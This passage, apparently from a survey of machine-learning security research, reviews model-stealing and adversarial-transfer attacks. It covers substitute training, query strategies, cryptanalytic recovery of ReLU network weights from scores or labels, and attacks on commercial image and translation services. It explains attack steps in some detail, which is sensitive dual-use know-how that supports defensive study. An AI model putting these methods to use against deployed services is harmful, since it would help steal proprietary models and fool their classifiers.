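Zhang and colleagues started from an odd earlier finding that adversarial training makes a model a better substitute when the changes made to the training images are small and a worse one when they are large. Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. The researchers trained substitutes on the targets' own training data, again without queries. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

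They attribute the oddity to the trade-off between smoothness and similarity described earlier. Adversarial training with small changes removes most of the curvature of the substitute's loss and reduces similarity only slightly. Training with larger changes removes little more curvature, while similarity keeps falling.

Zhang and colleagues then trained substitutes in many other ways and, for each target and perturbation size, correlated the substitutes' properties with their untargeted transfer rates. The correlation for accuracy ranged from −0.26 to 0.29, so accuracy hardly predicted transfer. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for gradient similarity and from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness. Similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer.

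On CIFAR-10, similarity mattered less and smoothness mattered more as ε grew. For one target, the correlation with similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76 as ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This fits the mathematics, because a gradient measured at the original image is a good guide only to nearby points.

Some training methods that help a classifier handle new images made it a much worse substitute. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. It lowered the average cosine between a substitute and a VGG16 target, which had a different design, from 0.141 to 0.036. At an ε of 8/255, untargeted transfer fell from 71.4% to 37.6% with light CutMix and to 15.7% with heavy CutMix.

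Other methods improved the substitute. The best results generally came from combining a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input with sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss. One such combination raised the cosine similarity with the VGG16 target to 0.219 and untargeted transfer to 96.6%, still without querying the target.

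A cosine of 0.219 seems low for such a high transfer rate, because if the boundaries were straight, the attacker would need a change about 4.6 times as large as with a perfect copy. VGG16's boundary may lie so close to most photographs that an ε of 8/255 permits a change of that size, or the attack may find better directions as it moves away from the original image. A perfect copy could add only 3.4 points here, but it could add far more to a harder attack, since the same substitute achieved only 32.9% for targeted attacks at an ε of 4/255.

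Smoothness alone didn't identify the best substitute. On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred better from substitutes trained with sharpness-aware minimization than from those trained with a penalty on the loss's input gradient in 23 of 24 comparisons, even though the penalty produced smoother models. On ImageNette, sharpness-aware minimization did worse than the penalty in 21 of 24. Because of these results, Zhang and colleagues dispute the advice to prefer smoother substitutes.

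In one of their experiments, the more similar substitute transferred less well. The target was trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images. A substitute also trained with mixup had an average cosine of 0.160 with such a target, compared with 0.038 for an ordinarily trained substitute. Yet the ordinary substitute achieved 69.25% untargeted and 37.46% targeted transfer, while the mixup substitute achieved 54.43% and 15.81%. Mixup tends to make CIFAR-10 models less smooth, which probably explains the difference.

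Training the substitute the same way as the target did help when the target was adversarially trained. Against the more strongly trained of two such targets, it raised untargeted transfer from 22.49% to 69.56%. Adversarial training also makes the substitute smoother, so its similarity to the target may not account for the whole gain.

### Different queries for the same budget

Goodfellow's claim concerns substitutes that learned from the target's answers, but none of the substitutes in these alignment studies did. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues, presents a detector for copying attempts and several ways for an attacker to choose queries. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), Moshruba and Parsa ran three of these query methods alongside the method of Papernot and colleagues.

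Each attacker in their experiment started with 100 images and could make 102,400 queries, each of which returned only a label. They used these queries to train a substitute with the same layers as the target. The methods differed in how they made new images from old ones:

- One gradient step, as in the original attack, changes each pixel by 0.1.
- Five small steps move the image away from its current label, by at most 8/255 per pixel.
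- Eleven steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label can move it by up to 64/255 per pixel.
- A brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel and needs no gradient.

Moshruba and Parsa then attacked the target model from each finished substitute, changing each pixel by up to 64/255. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the target model's label changed, and a targeted attack as successful if the model assigned a label chosen at random beforehand. The table shows three-run averages for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format.

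| Images | How the attacker made queries | Agreement with target on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Steps towards a random label | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Digits | One gradient step | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Digits | Small steps away from the label | 87.0% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| Digits | Brightness shift | 83.4% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Clothing | Steps towards a random label | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
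| Clothing | Small steps away from the label | 78.7% | 73.3% | 24.3% |
| Clothing | One gradient step | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Clothing | Brightness shift | 72.8% | 63.5% | 12.1% |

On both the digit and the clothing images, the copy that agreed with the target most often also had the highest transfer rates, but the size of its advantage was not closely related to the difference in agreement. On the digits, stepping towards random labels gave 2.3 percentage points more agreement than the single gradient step, and more than four times the targeted transfer. Agreement predicts transfer even less well across datasets. A digit copy that matched 96.1% of the target's labels and a clothing copy that matched 72.8% had almost the same targeted transfer rate.

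The most successful queries closely resembled the attack that followed. Both used eleven steps and a limit of 64/255, and the targeted attack also moved images towards a wrong label. The target had therefore already labelled many images like those the attacker would submit. Queries that stayed within 8/255 of their starting points provided few labels at the distances the attack would reach. An attacker can plan queries to resemble the attack, but the methods might rank differently under a different attack.

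Agreement grew quickly at first. With the single-step method, it rose on the digits from about 72% after training on the starting images to 89.8% after 800 queries and 96.3% after the whole budget. Moshruba and Parsa measured transfer only from the finished copies, so their experiment can't show how much the first 800 queries improved it. Later queries may matter more than agreement suggests, since the copies in the table with 96.1% and 98.4% agreement differed so much in targeted transfer.

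### Equal agreement with unequal transfer

Moshruba and Parsa tested whether spiking neural networks resist copying. The units in these networks communicate through brief pulses over time, as biological neurons do. The version they used converts each pixel into pulses at random, with brighter pixels producing more, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. The attackers still trained ordinary networks as substitutes.

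Three sets of images (the third was CIFAR-10) and four query methods gave twelve settings for comparing the spiking target with the ordinary one. Agreement on test images was lower for the spiking target in two settings, higher in six and within 2 points in four. Targeted transfer was lower for the spiking target in five settings, higher in one and within 2 points in six. Four of those last six are CIFAR-10 settings in which targeted attacks almost never worked on either target.

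The clothing images give the clearest comparison because the substitutes' agreement with the two targets differed by less than 2 points for all three gradient-based query methods. But with the single-step method, targeted transfer was 27.9% for the ordinary target and 5.7% for the spiking one. With steps towards random labels, it was 53.7% and 21.5%. On the digits, these two methods also gave lower agreement with the spiking target, so a worse copy might explain the lower transfer there.

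Lower transfer at equal agreement could mean either that the spiking target is harder to fool or that its copies are worse in a way that test images don't reveal. Moshruba and Parsa distinguished between these explanations by changing only the attacker. On the digits, with the single-step method, the attacker queried each image five times and kept the most common label. Repeated queries counted towards the budget, so the attacker could query at most 20,480 different images.

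Agreement barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.2%. Targeted transfer rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, roughly the rate for the ordinary target. The target and the final attack were the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the copy. Untargeted transfer also rose, from 24.5% to 63.6%, although some of those successes are random changes in the target's label.

Repeating the queries helped because the target's labels were less reliable away from ordinary images. The spiking target gave its most common answer 99.7% of the time on MNIST test images, but only 63.6% of the time on images of random pixels. As the attacker alters images to trace the boundary, the queries move away from ordinary digits and more of the labels are likely to be wrong. The copy then learns a distorted boundary, but a test on ordinary digits reveals little of the distortion because few labels there are noisy.

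Extra queries can make such a copy worse. In separate runs without repeated queries, average agreement peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries and then fell to 85.9%. When the attacker repeated queries and took majority votes, agreement did not decline in the later rounds.

The voting experiment used one image set, one query method and three runs. Within those limits, it supports Goodfellow's view that attacks transfer better when the substitute learns the target's boundary more accurately. It also shows that fidelity on ordinary images can fail to reflect the improvement at all.

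### Beyond digits and clothing

Copying was much less successful on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are in colour and more varied than the digits. After 102,400 queries, the substitutes gave the same label as the ordinary target on 22.6% to 30.7% of test images, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten classes. The targeted transfer rate was at most 6.4%.

Untargeted attacks nevertheless changed the target's label 43.7% to 51.0% of the time. A substitute that disagrees with the target on most photographs can't have learned much of the target's boundary, so some of this success probably reflects how easily changes of that size disturb the target. Moshruba and Parsa give no rate for random changes of the same size, which would help show how much. Targeted attacks test a substitute better because the attacker has to know which label lies beyond the boundary.

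An attacker with plenty of suitable photographs did far better on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes in the ordinary way on the target's training data, without querying the target. Their untargeted attacks transferred 71.4% to 93.0% of the time, with much smaller changes to the images. The two experiments used different networks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that, for photographs, good data can help an attacker more than a hundred thousand labels for altered versions of 100 starting images.

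Results may differ from all of these tests for services that handle full-size photographs and hundreds of labels. Larger images give the copy more directions in which it can be wrong while still agreeing with the original on ordinary inputs, and more labels mean more boundaries to learn. Real attackers also face restrictions that pixel limits don't capture. In the malware experiment, for example, an altered app has to evade the detector and still run.

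## How exact a copy can be

With suitable data, an attacker needs few queries to train a copy that usually agrees with the target. Moshruba and Parsa's attackers started with only 100 photographs and copied a CIFAR-10 classifier poorly, even after more than 100,000 queries. Jagielski and colleagues instead gave the attacker the target's own training photographs without their labels, and used a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. The copy matched the target on 88.8% of test images after 250 queries and on 94.0% after 4,000.

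Training does not easily close the remaining gap, and the gap is wider on the inputs that matter for a transfer attack.

### The limit on trained copies

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a trained copy can match its target when the attacker knows every detail of the target's training. They trained copies on one set of Fashion-MNIST clothing images labeled by the target. The network's starting weights and the order of the training data are normally random. The researchers matched both to the target's training, only one, or neither, and ran each version ten times.

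| Inputs | Both matched | Only data order matched | Only starting weights matched | Neither matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The percentages show how often the models gave the same label. The paper describes them in one place as agreement among the ten copies and in another as fidelity to the target. Even with both sources of chance matched, the models disagreed on 6.3% of ordinary images, because graphics processors don't always do the arithmetic identically. The disagreements were mostly on unusual images. Nearly all of 90 copies agreed on the labels of images in the most typical half of the test set.

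The row for adversarial examples matters most for a transfer attack. The models disagreed on these inputs four to five times as often as on ordinary images, so 93% agreement on a test set is weak evidence of how often they agree on inputs a short distance from it.

That row is not a transfer rate. The researchers made the adversarial examples on the target, using the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 25/255, but an attacker would make them on the copy. The table would also count different wrong labels from the two models as disagreement, even though an untargeted attack succeeds in that case.

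An attacker who can also see the target's gradients can make a slightly more faithful copy. In preliminary tests on the same kind of images, training the copy to match the gradients as well as the labels raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%.

### The target's mistakes are the hardest part to copy

An accurate target is easier to copy than an inaccurate one. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three targets on CIFAR-10 and made 180 copies of each under different conditions, using only the targets' labels. When the copy had the target's design and the attacker could query 45,000 of the original training images, the results were:

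| Target's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Target's correct labels that the copy reproduced | Target's wrong labels that the copy reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| 93.6% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

A copy can match a target's correct labels by learning the task, but the target's mistakes are specific to that model, so a target that makes fewer of them is easier to match. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the copy's fidelity. The limit isn't strict, since one of their copies, which had a larger design than its target, reached 91.95% fidelity when the target's accuracy was 91.76%.

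Oliynyk and colleagues did not measure transfer, and mistakes on ordinary photographs differ from those an attacker provokes, so their results don't show that accurate targets are easier to attack through a copy.

Their experiments also show that an attacker can badly misjudge how closely a copy matches its target. An attacker without real photographs used 45,000 pictures from an image generator to copy the most accurate target. The copy agreed with the target on 97.5% of held-out generated pictures but only 74.0% of real test photographs. Attackers who used a more varied collection of real photographs would have underestimated fidelity, measuring 83.5% on their own images when it was 91.8% on the target's test set.

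### Many different copies fit the same answers

Different copies can fit the same finite set of answers from a target model. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much copies with similar fidelity can differ. They extracted a copy of each target with two standard methods, then made variants of the copy by dropout, which switches off some of a network's units at random. They usually made 5,000 variants at each of ten dropout rates between 1% and 10%, and compared the variants' labels with those of the original copy.

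Three of the tasks used US census data, for example to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Fidelity to the target was mostly above 0.85 and often above 0.9. But between 20% and 100% of the people received a different label from at least one variant.

The upper figure is less serious than it sounds, because a person is counted if even one of the 5,000 variants gives them a conflicting label. If each of a thousand variants relabelled a different 0.1% of people, everyone would be counted, although any two variants would agree on almost everyone. Something like this happened on the task of predicting whether a person had moved house in the past year. At dropout rates up to 3%, between 40% and 100% of people received a conflicting label from at least one variant, but no single variant disagreed with the copy on more than a tiny share of people. On the income task, the most divergent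 variant disagreed with the copy on 8% to 10% of people.

The second measure is more relevant to an attacker who holds one copy. Another model with similar fidelity can label up to a tenth of cases differently, and the attacker may not be able to tell from the answers already collected which model is closer to the target on those cases. Baltz and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images and financial text. On chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 0.96 while the share of images with a conflicting label ranged from 30% to 74%.

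They left open how these differences affect adversarial transfer. An attacker might even benefit from the variants by searching for a change that fools many of them at once, as Liu and others did with separately trained classifiers. Such a change would depend less on the quirks of one copy. But dropout variants share almost all their weights, so they probably differ less than separate models would.

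### Some networks cannot be copied efficiently

Certain small networks are practically impossible to copy exactly, even for an attacker who sees their raw scores. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with networks that output zero everywhere except inside one small box, where each of k chosen features lies within a narrow interval. If each feature can take p values, there are pᵏ possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one, so finding the box can take about pᵏ queries. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values, so with ten pixels the attacker might need 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. Such a network needs a width of only 3k, or 30 neurons for ten pixels.

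The same network is trivial to copy with high fidelity, because a copy that always outputs zero agrees with it on all but one in 10²⁴ images drawn at random.

Checking whether a copy is exact can also be intractable. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks give the same output on every input is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

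Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and others that statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from noisy averages over the data, need exponentially more examples to copy deep networks with random weights as the networks get deeper. Many common training methods, including gradient descent, can be written as statistical-query algorithms.

These theorems concern the worst case or random weights, and trained networks may be easier to copy. They explain why every efficient method for exact copying needs assumptions about the target. They don't rule out methods that choose each query individually and study the exact output, because the result about statistical queries doesn't apply to such methods.

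### How an attacker can calculate the weights

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves, until a unit switches on or off and the rate changes. An attacker can find the points where the rate changes and calculate the weights from them.

Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

f(x, y) = 3 · ReLU(2x + y − 4) + 1

When 2x + y is below 4, the neuron outputs zero and f is 1. Above 4, f rises by 6 per unit of x and 3 per unit of y. An attacker who measures these changes in slope learns that the neuron's incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The overall scale of those weights stays unknown, but the attacker doesn't need it to copy f, because ReLU(6x + 3y − 12) + 1 gives the same output as f for every input.

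Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a practical attack on networks with one hidden layer:

1. The attacker queries points along a straight line through the input space. Two queries very close together give the slope at a point. If the slope differs between two points, the attacker calculates where the two straight segments should meet and queries that point. If the output there matches the calculation, the attacker has located a single bend. If not, more than one bend lies between the points, and the attacker searches a narrower range.
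2. At each bend, the attacker measures the change in slope along every input feature. This gives one neuron's incoming weights, up to their overall scale and sign.
3. The attacker then has to find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active. They choose a starting input and a direction that affects only this neuron, and move both ways. The output changes only on the active side.
4. Once the hidden layer is known, the output layer follows from a system of linear equations.

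The number of queries the attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in the target network. For MNIST networks with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, it took about 150,000 to 1.2 million queries. Copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters classified all 10,000 test images the same way as the target, and copies of the largest network differed from it on an average of two images.

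Rare measurement errors could do more damage, because a single wrong weight can spoil the calculation of the neuron's threshold and then the output layer. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong. One copy of a larger network agreed with its target on only 80% of test images. The researchers repaired this copy by keeping the recovered first-layer weights fixed and training the remaining values on the target's outputs, which raised agreement to 99.75%.

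They then used repaired copies to attack targets with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters. They ran a 20-step attack with an ε of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The transfer rate was 100% for every target size, although the copies of the largest MNIST network still disagreed with it on 0.69% of ordinary test images.

This confirms the mathematical prediction for an almost perfect copy. It doesn't show how much the last few points of fidelity help an attacker, because the researchers did not attack the same targets using ordinary trained copies. The targets were also simple, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified fewer than half of the test photographs correctly.

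### Deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer, the attacker no longer knows which layer a bend comes from and can't directly choose the inputs to the later layers. Small errors in one layer also grow in the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats extraction as codebreaking, with the weights as a secret key and the queries as messages chosen to reveal it. The attack recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs, and then handles the remaining layers as a smaller network.

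The method was also far more precise than the earlier one. It copied a one-layer digit network with 100,480 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output was within 0.00000004 of the target's for every input in the permitted range. When the researchers ran the earlier method on a network of this size, they could guarantee only that the outputs were within about 34 of each other. A copy can therefore agree with its target on nearly every test image without being close to functionally equivalent.

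The bottleneck was still finding each neuron's sign, which tells you the side on which it is active. In general, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer with 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Their deeper examples were therefore tiny, such as a network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The attacker nudges the input so that one neuron's input changes much more than the others'. The output usually changes more if that neuron is active, because an inactive neuron blocks the nudge. Repeating this at 200 points gives reliable evidence of the neuron's sign.

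The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and 1.25 million parameters. Combined with two faster techniques for the first and last layers, it recovered all 2,048 signs in an estimated 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test covered only the signs, so it did not demonstrate full recovery of a network that large, although the sign search had been the main obstacle.

### Exact copies from labels alone

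All of these attacks use the target's numerical outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that labels alone can be enough to make an exact copy, which the developers of the earlier attacks had thought a label-only service would prevent. The attack applies to networks with a single score, where the label reveals only whether the score is above zero. It finds points on the decision boundary, works out the boundary's slope at each one, and calculates the network's weights from those slopes. The copy's score is a fixed positive multiple of the target's, so both scores have the same sign and the boundaries coincide.

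The attack recovered networks with up to about 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. However, Chen and colleagues calculate that the number of queries doubles with each additional neuron, and the computing time grows even faster.

Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported a label-only attack in which neither the number of queries nor the running time grows exponentially. (The paper describes the earlier attack as needing only a polynomial number of queries, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' own analysis.) The new attack extracted nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

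The attack works because the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a neuron switches on or off. These angles carry information about the weights, as do the bends in the scores. An attacker who traces the boundary precisely enough can therefore recover the whole network and gain the equivalent of white-box access.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the attack can still become exponentially harder as networks get deeper. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the extraction of a layer, because the attacker rarely finds an input that switches it off. They propose getting around this by combining information from several layers. How often this happens probably depends on the network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found such neurons in their networks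 before training but never afterwards.

| Work | Target returns | Example network | Queries | Recovered in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw scores | 100,000 parameters, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | All weights, with occasional errors |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw score | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | 3.0 million | All weights |
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw score | 4,020 parameters, two hidden layers | 370,000 | All weights |
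| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw scores | 1.25 million parameters, eight hidden layers | Polynomial growth | Signs only |
| Chen and colleagues | Label | About 100,000 parameters | Exponential growth | All weights |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Label | Nearly 1 million parameters, four hidden layers | Polynomial growth, disputed | All weights |

An attacker would usually face harder conditions than those in these experiments. Carlini and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows how the layers are arranged and can submit any numbers as input, and that the target calculates with 64-bit precision. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels for each colour value, too few for the tiny steps needed to locate a bend. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list text inputs and transformers, the networks behind language models, as open problems. Size is another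 barrier. One image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues copied by training had 193 million parameters, roughly 200 times as many as the network in the 2024 label-only attack.

Four papers from 2026 describe work on some of these restrictions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* covers attackers who don't know the target's design. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* continue the work on extraction from labels alone. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, which attacks a proposed defence, cites extraction methods for convolutional networks, graph networks and softmax attention, a central component of transformers.

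### Targets built on public models

An attacker may not need to extract the part of a target model that is already public. Suppose a developer builds a face-recognition system from a public model by keeping its early layers unchanged and training only a new final layer. The attacker can download the public model, compute the early layers' output for an employee's photograph, and alter an intruder's photograph until it produces the same output. The final layer then receives the same input for both photographs, so it must give them the same label, whatever its weights are.

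This targeted attack would require no queries and no knowledge of the target's final decision boundary. The attacker would need to identify the public model, and a small ε may not allow a close enough match. If the developer also retrained the early layers, those layers' outputs will have shifted and the match will be only approximate.

Two of the targets in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments had the same design, but one started from weights trained on ImageNet and the other from random weights. After 1,000 queries, a copy that started from ImageNet weights had 82.7% fidelity to the first target and 82.5% to the second. Since fidelity was almost the same whether or not the target shared the copy's starting point, the trained weights probably helped the attacker at this stage mainly by making the task quicker to learn.

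With 45,000 queries, copies that started from ImageNet weights reproduced 51.4% of the wrong labels given by the target that also started from ImageNet weights, but only 21.1% of those given by the target that did not. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the shared training strategy explains the difference. If models with a common starting point also share the weaknesses that attackers exploit, fidelity on ordinary images would understate how useful such a copy is to an attacker. The comparison is based on two targets and fewer than a thousand mistakes in total.

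### Models inside apps and devices

When a developer ships a model inside an app, an attacker who can read the model's parameters from the app's files gets an exact copy without making any queries. Carlini and colleagues note that companies try to prevent this by tamper-proofing the model and obfuscating the code.

Those measures don't stop the attacker from running the model on chosen inputs, and Carlini and colleagues say their analysis covers obfuscated public models. Millions of queries are also easier to make on the attacker's own device, where there may be no fee per query and no operator watching the traffic. But the assumptions about precision and inputs still apply, and models on phones often calculate with fewer than 64 bits.

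Jagielski and colleagues describe how Batina and others used physical access to a microprocessor to recover a digit classifier's weights, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions and power use while it ran the network. The recovered weights had an average error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0000009 for the first-layer weights that Jagielski and colleagues calculated from queries to a network of similar size. But the physical method worked on networks of essentially any depth, while the query method was then limited to one hidden layer.

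## Tests on commercial services and reported attacks

Calculating a network's weights requires very precise outputs and usually some knowledge of its design, and commercial services seldom provide either. In the tests described here, researchers instead trained approximate copies or used ready-made models.

Many researchers who tested these attacks on commercial services targeted a model that they had a company train for them. Some companies train a model on data that a customer uploads, then host the model and charge for queries. The researchers can upload the data as customers, then attack the resulting model. They don't learn its design, so they attack it as an outsider would, but they do know its training data, and no other customer's system is at risk.

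### Digit classifiers on hosted platforms

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a platform that trained neural networks automatically. After 36 hours they had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy that returned only labels. They trained two substitutes using the six rounds of queries described earlier. One started from 150 MNIST images the target had not seen, and the other from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.

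The first substitute reached 81.20% accuracy and the second 67.00%. When the attack could shift each pixel by 30% of its brightness range, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second. It also mislabelled more of the first substitute's images at every other perturbation size tested except one.

The target was wrong on only about 5% of digits, so a substitute's accuracy is within about 5 points of its agreement with the target. The more accurate substitute was therefore the closer copy, and its attacks transferred better, but only by 5.5 points, compared with a 14-point lead in accuracy. The first substitute also had more starting images and so used more queries (9,600 against 6,400, since each round doubles the collection).

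These attacks were untargeted, and the attacker had little control over which wrong label the classifier gave. As the changes grew larger, the classifier labelled most images as 4s or 8s. At a shift of 25%, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) repeated the test on models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's platforms. Both models learned from the same digits and were about 92% accurate. The researchers again used only the labels and started from 100 images. They trained two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service mislabelled, again with a shift of 30%.

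| Service | Substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 refined queries | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |
| Google | Neural network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |

The middle column shows results with two refinements. The attacker periodically reverses the direction in which new images move away from old ones, and in later rounds makes new images from only a random sample of the collection.

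Within each row, the target, the attack and ε stay the same while the attacker makes more queries, so the comparison comes close to testing Goodfellow's claim directly. Going from 800 to 6,400 queries raised the neural network's transfer rate by 9 points on Amazon and nearly 13 on Google. It raised the logistic regression's rate by 0.2 points on Amazon and 3 on Google. The choice of queries could matter more than their number, since 2,000 refined queries gave the logistic regression a higher rate on Google than 6,400 plain ones.

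The researchers measured agreement between substitute and target only on models they ran themselves. In those tests, reversing the steps raised a neural network substitute's agreement with a neural network target from 78.01% to 89.28% of test digits. The same refinement probably also brought the substitutes closer to the commercial models, but the published figures don't show by how much.

Amazon's documentation revealed that its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a substitute of that type needed only 800 queries. But the 96% figure is weak evidence that copying the model made the attack more successful. In the same study, Papernot and colleagues independently trained five logistic regressions on separate sets of 10,000 digits, and attacks with the same 30% shift transferred between them more than 94% of the time. An attacker with 10,000 labelled digits could therefore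 probably have fooled Amazon's model almost as often without querying it. Querying mainly reduced the number of images the attacker needed, from 10,000 to 100.

Neural networks left more room for improvement. For five networks trained on separate sets, the lowest transfer rate between any two was 49%.

The researchers also tried to protect the Google model by adding adversarial digits to its training data and having Google retrain it. The retrained model still misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial digits made with a new neural-network substitute after three rounds of queries, and 100% after six. The researchers suspect that Google's platform used a simple type of model that can't learn to resist adversarial digits, but the company had not disclosed which type it used.

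### Copies of image services for a few dollars

The CIFAR-10 experiments showed that photograph classifiers are harder to copy than digit classifiers if the attacker trains a substitute from scratch. In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu, Yang and colleagues started from public networks that already recognised objects or faces. They retrained only the last few layers on a service's answers, and chose queries close to the substitute's decision boundary.

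The researchers copied six models on five commercial platforms. They had trained four of the models themselves. The other two were the companies' own products, an emotion recogniser from Face++ and an offensive-image filter from Clarifai, and the researchers did not know their training data.

| Service and task | Who trained the target | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
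| Microsoft, traffic signs | Researchers | 2,150 | 77.93% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | Researchers | 2,550 | 90.69% | 88.14% |
| Google, flowers | Researchers | 2,550 | 89.22% | 88.14% |
| IBM, faces | Researchers | 3,320 | 84.94% | 83.73% |
| Face++, emotions | Company | 2,000 | 72.10% | 70.76% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | Company | 1,500 | 92.10% | 91.60% |

The queries cost $1.00 for the Face++ copy, $1.80 for the Clarifai copy and $7.65 for the Microsoft flower model copy, which was the most expensive of the four with a published price.

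The choice of queries also made a large difference here. With 2,550 randomly chosen images, the copy of the Google flower model reached 60.10% accuracy, compared with 88.14% when the queries were near the boundary. The choice of public network mattered too. For emotions, the best starting point was a network trained to recognise faces.

Copies also became much more accurate as the attacker made more queries. The copy of Microsoft's flower model was 31.86% accurate after 510 queries, 72.35% after 1,530 and 88.14% after 2,550. Limiting each customer to a few hundred queries would have left this attacker with a poor copy, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

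A copy can be about as accurate as its target and still give different answers on many images. The Face++ model and its copy were right on 72.10% and 70.76% of the test images. If their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, they would agree on only about 43% of the images. For Clarifai's filter, which has only two labels and makes fewer mistakes, the lowest possible agreement is about 84%. True agreement is probably well above these minimums because the copies learned from the targets' answers, but the accuracies in the table don't measure how many adversarial examples would transfer. They do show that a thief can make a free substitute for a paid service at very little cost, which was the threat Yu and colleagues had in mind.

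### Translation services

The best commercial evidence that copying a model raises the transfer rate comes from machine translation. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the production English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to each service and trained a network on the returned translations. They estimated that the data for one copy could cost as little as $10.

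The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of one translation matches another. Against professional translations of news, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. The researchers also compared each copy's output with that of the service it imitated.

They used each copy to make two kinds of attack. In the first, they changed a few words of an English sentence to make one word in the German translation change to its opposite. In the second, they turned a threatening sentence into apparent gibberish that the copy still translated as the threat. They tried both on 200 sentences.

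| Service | BLEU between copy and service | Flips that worked on the copy | Flips that transferred | Gibberish that worked on the copy | Gibberish that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 65.6 | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 67.7 | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 69.0 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The transfer rates count only attacks that had already worked on the copy. About 19% of all the sentences the researchers tried to flip for Google fooled the real service. These attacks had to produce a particular result, so their rates aren't comparable with those for the untargeted attacks on digits.

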